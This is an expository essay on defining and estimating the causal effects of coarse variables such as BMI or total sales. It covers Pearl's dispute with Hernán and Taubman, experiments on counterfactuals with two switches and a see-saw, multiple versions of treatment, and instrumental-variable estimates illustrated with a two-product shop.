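Pearl replies to Hernán and Taubman that a state can have an effect of its own, whatever brought it about. He reads do(obesity = x) as a virtual intervention in which nature sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact, including the processes that respond to it. He attributes the side effects of diet and exercise to those interventions rather than to obesity. He compares this to research on smoking. Governments can ban cigarette advertising but can't directly stop people from smoking, yet researchers still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because the answer applies to other countries and policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, we could conclude that a higher cigarette tax wouldn't lower cancer rates.

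Pearl is right that we shouldn't count an intervention's side effects as effects of weight. Exercise, for example, may protect the heart of someone whose weight never changes. But even if an intervention lowers a man's BMI without side effects, we still have to specify whether it removes fat or muscle. Pearl avoids this problem by treating obesity as a list of many factors, of which BMI is "merely a coarse proxy". Setting every factor on the list sets the micro-state, but Hernán and Taubman were objecting to studies that had only the BMI. His reply therefore defends do(M = m) for a detailed state M, while do(BMI = 25) is still ambiguous.

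His other examples are harder to dismiss. By Hernán and Taubman's standard, he says, blood pressure has no well-defined effect on any organ, yet doctors measure it constantly. Under the gas law PV = nRT, nobody can change the pressure P without also changing the volume V, the temperature T or the amount of gas n, but we still talk about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride.

We can double the pressure in a rigid tank by doubling the amount of gas or by heating the gas from 300 to 600 kelvin. The force on the walls doubles either way, but only the heated tank will burn someone who touches it. Pressure therefore satisfies the agreement rule for force on the walls but not for burns. Blood pressure probably comes close to satisfying the rule for some outcomes, such as the strain on artery walls, which would explain why doctors find it useful. So Pearl's examples show only that we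 sometimes don't have to say how a coarse variable changes.

He also imagines a salesman with a miracle drug that reduces obesity. If you know that obesity has no effect on anything you care about, you can send him away without asking how the drug works. This is correct if none of the underlying factors has an effect, because all realizations then have the same effect, namely none. Knowing only that the coarse variable has zero effect isn't enough, because that may be true of one realization and not another. If the shop sells 25 more units of product 2 and five fewer of product 1, the total rises by 20 and revenue stays the same, but selling 20 more units of product 1 raises the total by the same amount and brings in 200 more.

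### What the person asking has to state

In his paper on the taxi drivers, Pearl argues against filling such gaps with a default. Structural models give no single value for "paint the wall green or purple", and he calls this "a wise warning to potential ambiguity". Past choices may be a poor guide here too, because a painter who used green on nine of her last ten walls may have run out of green.

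"Set BMI to 25" is the same kind of instruction, with a very long list of alternatives. Pearl and his opponents are therefore closer than their exchange suggests, since both would ask for more information before giving a single figure for the effect of BMI. Hernán and Taubman would ask for the action, such as a diet, while Pearl's approach requires the resulting state, such as the amounts of fat and muscle. In the shop, the manager could specify an action, "advertise product 1", or a resulting state, "sell ten more of product 1". The effect of the action includes the cost of the advertising, which is relevant if she is deciding whether to advertise. The effect of the resulting state is the value of the extra sales, however she gets them.

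Tsao and colleagues hold that every causal claim about an aggregate presupposes a realization distribution, so on their view refusing to state one only leaves it implicit. Stating it can be easy in a linear system. In a case they work through, the parts vary at random around averages that change linearly with the total. The random variation doesn't change the average effect, which depends only on how each extra unit is divided among the parts on average. For the shop's revenue, the manager only has to state product 1's share of each extra unit. With a thousand products, she would have to state 999 shares, which may be more than she knows or cares about.

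### Starting from the available actions

So far, the person asking has only had to say how X changes. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2024), in *A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions*, propose a more radical approach in which the available actions determine what counts as an intervention on X. According to the usual definition, an intervention on X affects other variables only through X. To check whether an action meets this definition, we must already know which variables X affects, but we wanted to use interventions to find that out.

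They start instead with a list of *elementary actions*, simple things that someone outside the system can do to it. Relative to that list, X causes Y if every action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or preserves X and changes the relation.

One of their examples is a cigarette machine. If we persuade some smokers not to buy, the machine sells fewer packets and takes less money. If we raise the price slightly, it takes more money but sells the same number of packets. The number of packets sold is therefore a cause of the money taken, even though each customer pays before the packet comes out.

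For coarse variables, even which of two variables is the cause can depend on the list. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider four quantities, X₁, X₂, Y₁ and Y₂. X₁ determines Y₁ and Y₂ determines X₂, each one for one. The coarse variables are the averages X̄ = (X₁ + X₂)/2 and Ȳ = (Y₁ + Y₂)/2. To raise either average by one, we have to raise its components by two in total.

| Action | Change in X̄ | Change in Ȳ |
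|---|---|---|
| Add 2 to X₁ | +1 | +1 |
| Add 2 to Y₁ | 0 | +1 |
| Add 2 to X₂ | +1 | 0 |
| Add 2 to Y₂ | +1 | +1 |

Someone who can act only on X₁ and Y₁ finds that changing X̄ changes Ȳ, while Ȳ can change without affecting X̄, and concludes that X̄ causes Ȳ. Someone who can act only on X₂ and Y₂ concludes the opposite, and both have described the same system correctly. Unlike the people in the shop, who disagreed about the size of an effect, these two disagree about its direction, and knowing how all four quantities work doesn't settle the disagreement. Someone who can perform all four actions reaches neither conclusion, because each depends on some of the actions being unavailable.

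The list can also change with circumstances. Janzing and Garrido Mejia compare the total food a hutch of rabbits eats in a day with the food eaten per rabbit. When food is plentiful, adding rabbits raises only the total, while an appetizer raises both quantities, so food per rabbit causes the total. When food is short, adding rabbits lowers only the amount per rabbit, while providing more food raises both, so the total causes food per rabbit.

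This approach suits people who have a few specific actions they can take, but it doesn't remove the ambiguity in the shop example. If the staff can advertise either product, one campaign raises revenue by 10 per extra unit sold and the other by 2. One version of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's definition requires all actions that change X to move X and Y along the same curve, and these two campaigns don't. Under this definition, total sales aren't a cause of revenue unless we remove one of the campaigns from the list of actions. The requirement resembles the agreement rule, applied to the actions we have listed.

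We also have to decide which actions are elementary. Janzing and Garrido Mejia discuss a customer who moves money between a savings account and a transactions account, and pays money into or out of the transactions account. By their definition, the savings balance causes the transactions balance. If the customer made all outside payments through the savings account, the direction would reverse. They admit that calling an action elementary often reflects what seems natural to us. Someone who distrusts such judgments could describe only the effects of the actions, but Janzing and Garrido Mejia think this gives up on understanding what happens inside the system.

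### When a prediction fails

A causal claim that doesn't specify its interventions is also hard to refute. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, show this with a dialogue about two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia tells him that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries other actions until one leaves A's distribution unchanged, and she takes that result as confirming her prediction.

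Omar's result was bound to agree with Sofia, because she rejected every action that changed A. If B were the cause, setting B to 5 would raise the average of A to 2.5, using the numbers in the dialogue. That result would have refuted her, but she would have rejected the experiment too. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if we interpret interventions in her way, every causal model that fits the observed data also passes every experimental test. They also prove that any interpretation with four properties we might want is circular in this way. In their view, scientists usually avoid the circle through experimental protocols, background knowledge and shared conventions, which restrict what counts as carrying out an intervention.

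A coarse variable makes Sofia's excuse especially easy to use. Suppose an analyst claims that each extra unit sold brings in 2.8. The staff sell ten more units of product 2 and bring in 20 instead of the predicted 28. The analyst can reply that the staff changed the mix of products as well as the total. This reply is fair if the analyst said beforehand that a tenth of the extra units should be of product 1. If the analyst adds this condition only after seeing the 20, no sales figures could count against the claim. So it is worth stating the realization in advance even when nobody doubts what the manager meant.

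### How much detail is enough

Any description of an action leaves something out. Janzing and Garrido Mejia point out that a strict speed limit can reduce traffic on a road by sending drivers down other roads, while better public transport reduces it without diverting them. "Reduce the traffic" is therefore too vague. But "improve public transport" doesn't specify the routes, fares or frequency, and an expensive bus that runs twice a day won't attract the same drivers as a cheap one that runs every ten minutes.

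The cholesterol example has the same problem. In the table from the first section, we removed the ambiguity by saying what happens to LDL and HDL. But an encyclopedia passage that Pearl quotes in an appendix says the size of LDL particles also matters for heart disease. If so, "lower LDL" is ambiguous too, and we would need to say which particles the treatment removes.

We have to stop specifying the intervention at some point. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.*, ask their opponents what makes an intervention well defined. One answer is Hernán's call, quoted by Vandenbroucke and colleagues, for "a widely shared consensus about the relevant interventions". But researchers can reach a consensus too early. In Spirtes and Scheines's story, they could all have agreed that a low-cholesterol diet was a clear intervention, because none of them knew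 that there were two kinds of cholesterol.

The usual answer is to keep specifying until the remaining versions of the action no longer differ in effect. VanderWeele's "treatment variation irrelevance", which appeared in the first section, expresses the same idea. If V(a) is the set of versions that fit the description a, we can stop when

P(Y = y | do(v)) is the same for every v in V(a)

and for every outcome y. If we replace the description a with "X = x", this becomes the agreement rule. The people who refused a default have therefore adopted that rule after all, and they apply it to a more detailed description.

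This is still an improvement on applying it to X directly. "Sell ten more units" fails the test for revenue, but "sell ten more units of product 1" passes, since every such unit brings in 10 whoever buys it. The manager gets a definite answer by adding one detail. How much detail she needs depends on the outcome. If she asks about profit, and the shop pays to deliver to some customers, she also has to say who the customers are. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* therefore describes the requirement as having well-defined interventions on X "with respect to Y".

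She may also not need an exact answer. Suppose she has a bill of 50 to pay, and the staff can only add sales. If a of the ten extra units are of product 1, the ten units bring in 20 + 8a, so she can tell the staff to include at least four units of product 1. The remaining versions bring in between 52 and 100, which is always enough to pay the bill. The agreement rule then applies to the question "can we pay?", and the staff can choose any of these versions.

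We can't tell whether the remaining versions differ in effect without knowing something about their effects. The manager can read the prices off the shelf, but the cholesterol researchers didn't know what distinguished their diets, so they couldn't have known that their description was too vague. We can stop adding detail when nothing we know gives us a reason to continue, but a later discovery may show that we stopped too soon.

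Often we have to stop specifying the intervention while its versions still differ. A trial of "an hour of exercise a day" probably includes runners, swimmers and people who walk the dog. Its result is an average over the kinds of exercise the participants chose, so anyone who uses it to predict the effect on other people is relying on the conditional rule for the choice of exercise. The prediction may be wrong if the participants had access to a swimming pool and the new patients don't.

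## Which rule fits people's judgments about hypothetical changes

People seldom specify interventions in this much detail, yet they usually seem to understand each other. If speakers share a default realization rule, a manager who asks for ten more units may not need to say more, because her staff would fill in the details as she would. Linguists have tested how people interpret "if" sentences whose condition can come about in several ways. In the best-known test, most people didn't follow the minimal-change rule.

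### Two switches and a light

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, asked people to imagine a long hallway with a light in the middle and a switch at each end. The light is on when the switches are both up or both down, and off otherwise. Both switches are currently up, so the light is on. Each participant saw a wiring diagram and judged one of five sentences about how things could be different as "true", "false" or "indeterminate".

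The participants were native speakers of American English, recruited online. Each also judged a false control sentence, "If switch A and switch B were both down, the light would be off". Ciardelli and colleagues excluded 38% of the 2,299 participants, mostly for getting this sentence wrong, and kept 1,425.

| If … | … the light would be | Participants | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
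| switch A was down | off | 256 | 66.0% | 2.3% | 31.6% |
| switch B was down | off | 235 | 65.1% | 3.0% | 31.9% |
| switch A or switch B was down | off | 362 | 69.3% | 3.9% | 26.8% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | off | 372 | 22.0% | 36.6% | 41.4% |
| switch A and switch B were not both up | on | 200 | 21.5% | 31.5% | 47.0% |

"Not both up" is a coarse condition. The micro-state is the pair of switch positions, and three pairs satisfy the condition: only A down, only B down, or both down. The light is off if exactly one switch is down and on if both are.

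The minimal-change rule makes the same prediction here for every measure of closeness, although it usually predicts nothing until someone chooses one. Under the rule, anyone who thinks the light would be off if A was down, and also if B was down, should think it would be off if the switches were not both up. If A is down in a closest possibility where the switches are not both up, no other possibility with A down can be closer, because the switches are not both up in those either. That possibility is therefore one of the closest with A down, so the light is off in it. The same reasoning applies if B is down.

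About two-thirds of participants accepted each of the simple sentences, but only 22% accepted "not both up". Since each person judged only one of the five sentences, the experiment can't directly show anyone breaking the rule. But if 66% of people accept one simple sentence and 65% accept the other, at least 31% must accept both, and the minimal-change rule requires all of them to accept "not both up" too.

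The agreement rule does better. The three realizations of "not both up" don't all have the same effect on the light, so the rule supports neither "off" nor "on". More than three-quarters of participants declined to call either sentence true. In a follow-up, Ciardelli and colleagues changed the wiring so that the light was on only if both switches were up. All three realizations then turn the light off, and 85% of participants accepted the sentence that 22% had accepted in the main experiment. The 22% figure therefore can't be due just to the sentence being hard to understand.

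But "switch A was down" can also be realized in more than one way, with B up or down. If we let B vary, the agreement rule gives no definite effect here either. Two-thirds of participants apparently kept B where it was. Ciardelli and colleagues suggest that many of those who answered "indeterminate" ignored the current positions and took the sentence as a general statement about the circuit. The order of the sentences also mattered. Of the people who saw "If switch A was down, the light would be off" first, 80% judged it true, compared with only 53% of those who had just read the control sentence about moving both switches.

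### What people hold fixed

Ciardelli and colleagues propose that a supposition calls some facts into question, and that people normally hold all other facts fixed. A fact is called into question if it helps make the supposition false, or if it causally depends on a fact that does. A fact helps make a supposition false if adding it to some set of facts that is compatible with the supposition makes the set incompatible. For example, "B is up" is compatible with "not both up", but adding "A is up" makes it incompatible, so the supposition calls A's position into question, and likewise B's. On this account, people then consider every arrangement of the two switches that satisfies the supposition, with no preference for small changes. The supposition "A is down" conflicts only with A's being up, so B stays up.

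This fits the switches, but it is very strict for a total. Supposing that the shop had sold ten more units in all calls both sales figures into question, so every mix with the new total counts, including mixes that bring in less money than before. "If the shop had sold ten more units, it would have taken more money" therefore isn't true under this rule, though most people would probably accept it. Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals*, also argues that the theory makes wrong predictions, because it in effect requires every way of making a supposition true to give the same result. He proposes choosing the intervention probabilistically instead, which is closer to the conditional rule.

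The theory also needs a separate explanation for "A or B was down", which 69% accepted. This condition has the same three realizations as "not both up". In a pretest that showed both switches down, 81% of people judged "switch A or switch B is down" true, and 91% judged "switch A and switch B are not both up" true, so few people took "or" to rule out both being down. Ciardelli and colleagues think "or" introduces two suppositions, which people check one at a time. On this account, people imagine A down with B still up, then B down with A still up, and never consider moving both.

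This result is a problem for all the default rules. The conditional, minimal-change and agreement rules each start from the set of micro-states that satisfy a condition. The two wordings describe the same set, so each rule must give the same answer for both, but people accepted one three times as often as the other. A rule that matched people's judgments would have to depend on how the speaker describes the change as well as which micro-states the description allows.

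### Is "not" responsible?

Other linguists attribute the problem to the word "not" and want to keep the minimal-change rule. Schulz (2019), in *The similarity approach strikes back*, argues that the problem is more general than Ciardelli and colleagues thought and that their theory doesn't solve it. In her version of the hallway, A is up, B is down and the electricity is off. Participants judged whether the light would still be off if the electricity was working and the switches were not both up. The switches already satisfy their part of the condition, so the smallest change is just to restore the power, and the light stays off. Ciardelli and colleagues' theory predicts the same, because only the lack of electricity makes the supposition false. Yet 59% of participants judged the sentence false and 26% judged it true, according to Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg (2022), in *Alternatives in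 counterfactuals*. People seem to reconsider how a condition comes about when a sentence mentions it, even if it already holds.

Romoli and colleagues ran experiments with a simpler scenario. Twins Arthur and Bill are both on the left of a see-saw, which balances if exactly one of them moves to the right. Since left and right are the only options, "on the right" and "not on the left" mean the same thing. The percentages below come from the statistical models they fitted to the answers. The first three experiments had about 200 participants each, divided among the sentences.

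| If … | Share who judged "the see-saw would be balanced" true |
|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | |
| Arthur or Bill were on the right | 64% |
| Arthur or Bill were not on the left | 25% |
| Arthur and Bill were not both on the left | 22% |
| **Experiment 2** | |
| Arthur (or, for some participants, Bill) was on the right | 85% |
| Arthur (or, for some participants, Bill) was not on the left | 30% |
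| Arthur and Bill were not both on the left | 32% |
| **Experiment 3** | |
| Arthur was on the right or Bill was on the right | 73% |
| Arthur was not on the left or Bill was not on the left | 30% |

Ciardelli and colleagues can't easily explain the drop from 85% to 30%, because supposing that Arthur is not on the left doesn't call Bill's position into question. Participants also chose pictures of how things would look if the supposition were true. Only 11% of those who read "on the right" included the picture with both twins on the right, compared with about half of those who read "not on the left" and about three-quarters of those who read "not both on the left".

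Participants who answered "indeterminate" then said whether they were unsure or thought there was no right answer. In each of these three experiments, about four in five said there was no right answer, as the agreement rule implies when realizations disagree. A fourth experiment, with 300 people, tested sentences without "if". "Not" also made people somewhat less likely to judge these sentences true, but the effect was larger in the "if" sentences, so general difficulty with "not" can't explain all of it.

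Schulz and Romoli et al. both conclude that "not" divides a supposition into several alternatives, and that the outcome has to follow from each of them. Within each alternative, people still look for the closest possibility. Schulz derives the alternatives from the words that "not" applies to. This gives three alternatives for "not both on the left" but only one for "Arthur was not on the left", so her version doesn't explain the second experiment. Romoli et al. derive them from the question the speakers are discussing. If the question is where each twin is, "Arthur was not on the left" covers two cases, one with Bill on the left and one with Bill on the right. If the question is only where Arthur is, the sentence covers a single case, and the closest possibility leaves Bill where he is.

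This preserves the minimal-change rule, but only within each alternative. The agreement rule applies between the alternatives, and it explains why people reject "not both up".

The evidence about "not" also conflicts. When Ciardelli and colleagues replaced "down" with "not up", 60% of participants still accepted "if switch A or switch B was not up, the light would be off", compared with 25% for the similar sentence about the twins. Romoli and colleagues note that this test excluded 72% of its participants, which makes the 60% less reliable, but they don't claim to have explained the difference fully.

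*New Experimental Evidence Against the Similarity Approach to Conditionals* (McHugh and Klochowicz, 2024) tests another consequence of the minimal-change rule. Suppose B would be true if A were, A would be true if B were, and C would be true if A were. The rule implies that C would also be true if B were. This is because the first two claims make the closest A-possibilities the same as the closest B-possibilities, so C holds in both. Half of the participants judged this inference invalid in at least one scenario. A single careless answer would put someone in that half, so the figure may overstate how many people reject the inference.

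### From "A or B" to each of them

"If John had taken Syntax or Semantics, he would solve this exercise" seems to imply that he would solve it if he had taken Syntax, and also if he had taken Semantics. Linguists call this inference *simplification*. It supports the agreement rule, because it requires the outcome to follow from each way of meeting the condition. For someone in the cholesterol example with high HDL and high LDL, "If either her HDL or her LDL were low, her risk would be lower" implies that low HDL would lower her risk. Low HDL would actually raise her risk, so we should reject the sentence.

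The minimal-change rule doesn't guarantee simplification, because one alternative may be much closer than the other. In an example from the linguist Luis Alonso-Ovalle, which Ciardelli and colleagues discuss, a farmer says that the harvest would have been huge if the weather had been good or the sun had grown cold. Good weather is much closer to what happened, so the rule makes the sentence true. But it sounds false, because a cold sun would have ruined the harvest.

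But simplification can't always hold. The philosophers Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen gave a standard counterexample. Spain stayed out of the Second World War, but it seems true that if it had fought on the Axis side or the Allied side, it would have fought on the Axis side. Simplification would then give "if Spain had fought on the Allied side, it would have fought on the Axis side", which is absurd. The original sentence is about which alternative would have come about. Similarly, a shop assistant who says "if we had sold ten more units, they would have been product 2" is describing the realization distribution. The agreement rule can't make either sentence true, because it gives no realization priority over the others.

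Simplification also conflicts with the basic logical principle that we can replace a condition with an equivalent one. A match is struck exactly when it is either struck, or struck and wet. If a match would light when struck, replacement gives "if it were struck, or struck and wet, it would light". By simplification, it would then light if it were struck and wet. We therefore have to give up simplification, give up replacement, or accept that conclusion. People judged equivalent conditions differently in the case of the two switches, which is an independent reason to give up replacement. Other linguists, including Moysh Bar-Lev and Danny Fox, treat simplification as something hearers infer from the speaker's choice of words. On this view, hearers can drop the inference when it makes no sense, as in the Spain example.

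### Probabilities and requests

These results provide little evidence for or against the conditional rule, because it predicts a probability and the participants judged whether sentences were true. If people left the switches in each of the four combinations equally often, the rule would give a two-thirds chance that the light is off, given "not both up". Someone who thought so might answer "indeterminate", or "true" because "off" is more likely. The second way of answering can't have been common, since "off" and "on" got almost the same share of "true" answers. But nobody told the participants how often each combination occurred, so they may have had no distribution to use. Unlike the switch and see-saw experiments, a better test would give participants those frequencies and ask for the chance that the light is off.

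Even a complete theory of "if" sentences wouldn't be enough to determine how to carry out a request. Suppose someone in the hallway says "make sure the switches aren't both up". We may have to consider all three realizations to judge what would follow from that condition, but we need only one to comply. We can comply by moving one switch or both. We should move one if the person wants the hallway dark, and both if she wants it to stay lit. The right choice depends on her reason for asking, which we can't learn from people's judgments about the "if" sentence.

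Ciardelli and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Schwarz and others on the sentence "Maria asked Bob to invite Fred or Sam to the barbecue". People took it to mean "but not both" 65% of the time, whereas in the pretest with the switches, at most 19% could have read "switch A or switch B is down" that way. People may therefore assume that a request asks for no more than it has to, which would favour small changes. But the participants in the 2008 experiment were interpreting a report of a request, not deciding how to carry it out. Even if Bob understands that he should invite only one person, he needs to know what Maria wants in order to choose between Fred and Sam.

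## Which rule matches what data can estimate

We need data to estimate what a hypothetical change would do, because we can't learn this from how people understand the change. The data often contain only the coarse variable and the outcome. An analyst who has weekly totals and revenue but no product-level records can estimate the effect under some rules but not others. Even a correct estimate for one shop may not hold for another.

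### Averaging over versions of a treatment

Patients who choose surgery often can't choose the surgeon. If some surgeons are better than others, "surgery" is a coarse treatment with several versions. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, ask what a study estimates if it records only who had the treatment and not which version they got. Write A for the treatment and K for the version. If nothing confounds K and the outcome Y,

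E(Y | A = a) = Σₖ P(K = k | A = a) · E(Y | do(K = k))

The study estimates an average over versions, weighted by how often each version occurs among people who had the treatment. With measured confounders, the same formula applies within each group of people who have the same confounder values. If K is the micro-state and A is the coarse value, this is the theorem behind the conditional rule, and it needs no data on versions.

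But it may need data on what causes the versions. VanderWeele and Hernán give the example of a health plan that influences both whether a patient has surgery and who performs it. Suppose half of all patients belong to a plan whose surgeon's patients survive 90% of the time, and half to a plan whose surgeon's patients survive 50% of the time. Without surgery, 60% survive under either plan. If 80% of the first plan's members have surgery and 20% of the second's, then 82% of surgical patients survive, so surgery appears to add 22 percentage points. If everyone had surgery with their own plan's surgeon, only 70% would survive, a gain of 10 points. An analyst who wants the second figure has to adjust for the health plan, even though it affects survival only through the surgery. (The 22 points are the effect of a different policy, under which everyone gets a surgeon at random and four in five get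 the good one.)

The choice of rule also affects which data we need. Sarah Taubman and others asked in 2008 how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. They considered two hypothetical interventions. In the first, which follows the minimal-change rule, people who do less go up to exactly 30 minutes. In the second, which follows the conditional rule, each of them gets a number of minutes drawn at random from similar people who already do at least 30. If people who reach 30 minutes do an hour on average, someone who now does 10 minutes gains 20 under the first intervention and about 50 under the second.

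VanderWeele and Hernán give a formula for each rule. To use the first, we need to know how many minutes each person exercises so that we can find those who do exactly 30. The second averages over the minutes, so we only need to know whether each person exercises for at least 30.

An estimate of this kind can describe an intervention that nobody could carry out. VanderWeele and Hernán analyse data on 229 older adults, divided by whether they scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80. Scoring above 35 was associated with scoring 2.44 points higher on a later depression scale from 0 to 60 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If the analysis controls for all confounding, this difference estimates the effect of giving each person in one group a loneliness level drawn from the people above 35, and each person in another group a level drawn from the rest. They concede that no such trial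 could realistically take place, and add that without knowing the underlying treatment, it is hard to tell whether the analysis controls for the right confounders.

### When the mix of versions changes

VanderWeele and Hernán warn that "treatment is better than control on average" is always a statement about current ways of assigning versions. This makes it risky to use the average anywhere else, a problem Hernán and VanderWeele take up in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), with "prevention of obesity" as an example of a treatment that has many possible implementations. Even if every version has the same effect in two populations, the average outcomes under treatment differ by

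Σₖ [P₁(k) − P₂(k)] · E(Y | do(K = k))

where P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of the versions among treated people in each population. The difference is zero if the frequencies match or if all versions have the same effect, which is the agreement rule. Otherwise it will be zero only by luck.

In the shop, the conditional rule gives 2 + 8v₁/(v₁ + v₂) per extra unit, where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the two products' sales. The prices are 10 and 2 in every row of the table. The first row is the original shop, and the last is the branch in the other town.

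| Variance of product 1 | Variance of product 2 | Variance of the total | Revenue per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 9.2 |

The second row could be the original shop after it finds a more reliable supplier for product 2. Sales of product 2 become steadier, and the effect of an extra unit more than doubles although prices stay the same. In the other three rows, total sales vary by the same amount, so an analyst who compared only total sales could conclude that the shops were alike and use 2.8 when the right figure is 9.2.

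*Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* describes the usual statistical methods for carrying results from one population to another as adjusting for effect modifiers, which are characteristics that change how well a treatment works. These methods don't address the shop's problem. The shop has no effect modifiers, since a unit of product 1 brings in 10 whoever buys it. Such methods also often assume that variation in how a treatment is given doesn't affect the outcome, as one of the assumptions in *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* implies. That may be reasonable for a standard pill, but it is less so for "starting breastfeeding", an example from *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers*, because some mothers stop within three months, others carry on, and some also use formula.

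Analysts who have recorded the versions can replace the old frequencies with new ones. VanderWeele and Hernán show how to do this when asking how much better black patients on ventilators would do if they received the same quality of treatment as white patients. Analysts weight the outcomes of black patients at each level of quality by how often similar white patients receive that level. Head office could do the same for its branches if it had sales figures for each product.

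### What an instrument estimates

These results all require that no hidden variable confounds the micro-state and the outcome. When one does, economists and epidemiologists often use an *instrumental variable*, which changes the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no causes with the outcome. Angrist and Krueger used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of schooling on wages. Others have used restaurant prices to study how calories affect body weight.

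Suppose the shop sends out vouchers in randomly chosen weeks. Footfall, which raised both sales and the vending machine's takings in an earlier example, is on average the same in weeks with and without vouchers, so it can't explain a difference between them. To estimate the effect of total sales on revenue, we divide the rise in revenue by the rise in total sales. The table shows the estimates that four different vouchers would give, ignoring the cost of the discount.

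| What the voucher does | Product 1 | Product 2 | Total units | Revenue | Estimate per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes product 1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +10 | 10 |
| Promotes both | +1 | +1 | +2 | +12 | 6 |
| Promotes product 2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 | 2 |
| Draws some customers from product 2 to product 1 | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +9 | 18 |

All four vouchers deal with the footfall, yet the estimates run from 2 to 18, and the last is higher than either price. Tsao and colleagues give the general formula. Let X again be the weighted sum Σ αⱼXⱼ, with each unit of part j adding βⱼ to the outcome, and let one unit of the instrument raise part j by δⱼ. The instrument then raises the outcome by Σ βⱼδⱼ and the aggregate by Σ αⱼδⱼ, so the estimate is

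Σ βⱼδⱼ / Σ αⱼδⱼ

The effect of setting X is Σ βⱼdⱼ, where dⱼ is the average change in part j for each extra unit of X. The two agree whatever the βs are only if

dⱼ = δⱼ / Σ αₗδₗ for every part j

with the sum running over all the parts l. Tsao and colleagues call this an *instrument-tuned* intervention, since it splits each extra unit among the parts in the same proportions as the instrument does. They consider it highly contrived, because it would take either an extraordinary coincidence or detailed knowledge of how the instrument affects each part.

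This rule is less contrived when the instrument is also the policy. A manager who plans to send out more of the same vouchers will raise sales in the proportions that the estimate reflects. But she hardly needs to know the effect of total sales, since she can directly compare revenue in weeks with and without vouchers. The estimate is most useful for predicting the effect of a different policy, but a different policy is likely to change the proportions. For example, quarter of birth presumably affects schooling by keeping some teenagers in school a little longer. The resulting estimate may be a good guide to the effect of raising the school-leaving age but a poor guide to the effect of adding a year of kindergarten.

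Tsao and colleagues ran two simulations in which the total was the sum of two parts. The instrument moved both parts equally, and a hidden factor affected both parts and the outcome. Each unit of the second part added 2 to the outcome.

In the first simulation, whoever set the total raised the first part by two and lowered the second by one for each extra unit, so the slopes d were (2, −1). The true effect was then 2β₁ − 2, while the target of the instrument's estimate was β₁/2 + 1. These are equal only at β₁ = 2, where both parts have the same effect. At β₁ = 4, the true effect is 6 and the target is 3. At β₁ = −1, the true effect is −4 and the target is 0.5, which has the wrong sign.

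The second simulation fixed β at (1, 2) and varied d₁, the first part's share of each extra unit. The true effect was 2 − d₁, so it fell from 4 to 0 as d₁ went from −2 to 2. The estimate approaches 1.5 as the sample grows, which is right only if d₁ = 0.5, so more data would not correct the error at other values of d₁.

The slopes in the first simulation make the problem look worse than it often is. Few people would raise a total by cutting one of its parts. If both shares lie between 0 and 1, the true effect lies between β₁ and 2, and the instrument's estimate is aimed at the midpoint. The error is then at most half the difference between the two parts' effects. In general, Tsao and colleagues show that the true effect minus the target of the estimate is

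Σ (βⱼ − ταⱼ)(dⱼ − sⱼ)

where sⱼ is the instrument-tuned value of dⱼ and τ can be any number. A part therefore contributes nothing if its effect is τ times its weight or if its share matches the instrument's. With a thousand products, of which all but three had the same price, a manager would only have to match the instrument's shares for those three. In the shop, the gap is 8(d₁ − s₁). For staff who follow the conditional rule when the voucher promotes both products, it is 8(0.1 − 0.5) = −3.2, the difference between 2.8 and 6.

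### Looking for disagreement in the data

The answer would not depend on the instrument or the staff if every part had the same effect per unit of the total. This is difficult to check from totals alone. Tsao and colleagues prove that, in linear models with normally distributed variables, a total with hidden parts can produce exactly the same data as a treatment with no parts and an instrument that affects the outcome directly. An analyst who sees only the instrument, the total and the outcome therefore can't tell hidden parts from a bad instrument.

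Two instruments are better than one because their estimates should agree if all the parts have the same effect. The Sargan test is the standard check for a difference between the estimates. Tsao and colleagues tried it on simulated data sets of 1,000 observations. It worked as expected when both instruments were strong, defined as having a correlation above 0.5 with the total. When one of the correlations was below 0.2, the test had very little power at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When both were below 0.2, it had practically none, even at a false-alarm rate of 50%. They recommend using strong instruments and accepting a high rate of false alarms.

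Passing the test doesn't show that the parts have equal effects. If a voucher and a poster each promote the two products equally, both give an estimate of 6 and the test is passed. Failing the test may mean that one instrument is invalid, or that the two instruments influence different kinds of people who respond differently.

If the data include the parts, a more direct test is to compare the average outcomes of people who have the same total but different combinations of parts, as *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment* does. If nothing confounds the parts and the outcome, any real difference shows that the total is too coarse. But an analyst with these data could often estimate the effects of the parts instead of using the total.

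### Averaging the effects of the parts

Caetano and colleagues propose estimating a weighted average of the effects of adding one unit to one part while the other parts stay the same. They prefer this to estimating the effect of the total. The weights can't be negative, so the average can't be negative if every part has a positive effect. For the shop, each effect is 10 or 2, so the average lies between 2 and 10.

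An ordinary comparison of people with different totals offers no such guarantee. Suppose children can do homework, music or sport, and we compare those who do two activities with those who do one. If 80% of the first group do music and sport and 80% of the second do only homework, then at least 60% of the weight goes to pairs of children who differ in all three activities, however we match the groups.

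The study used data on children's noncognitive skills and the time they spend on enrichment activities. For some estimated effects of total time, at least 30–40% of the weight fell on comparisons in which time on one activity rose while time on another fell. Excluding these comparisons made the estimates roughly twice as large.

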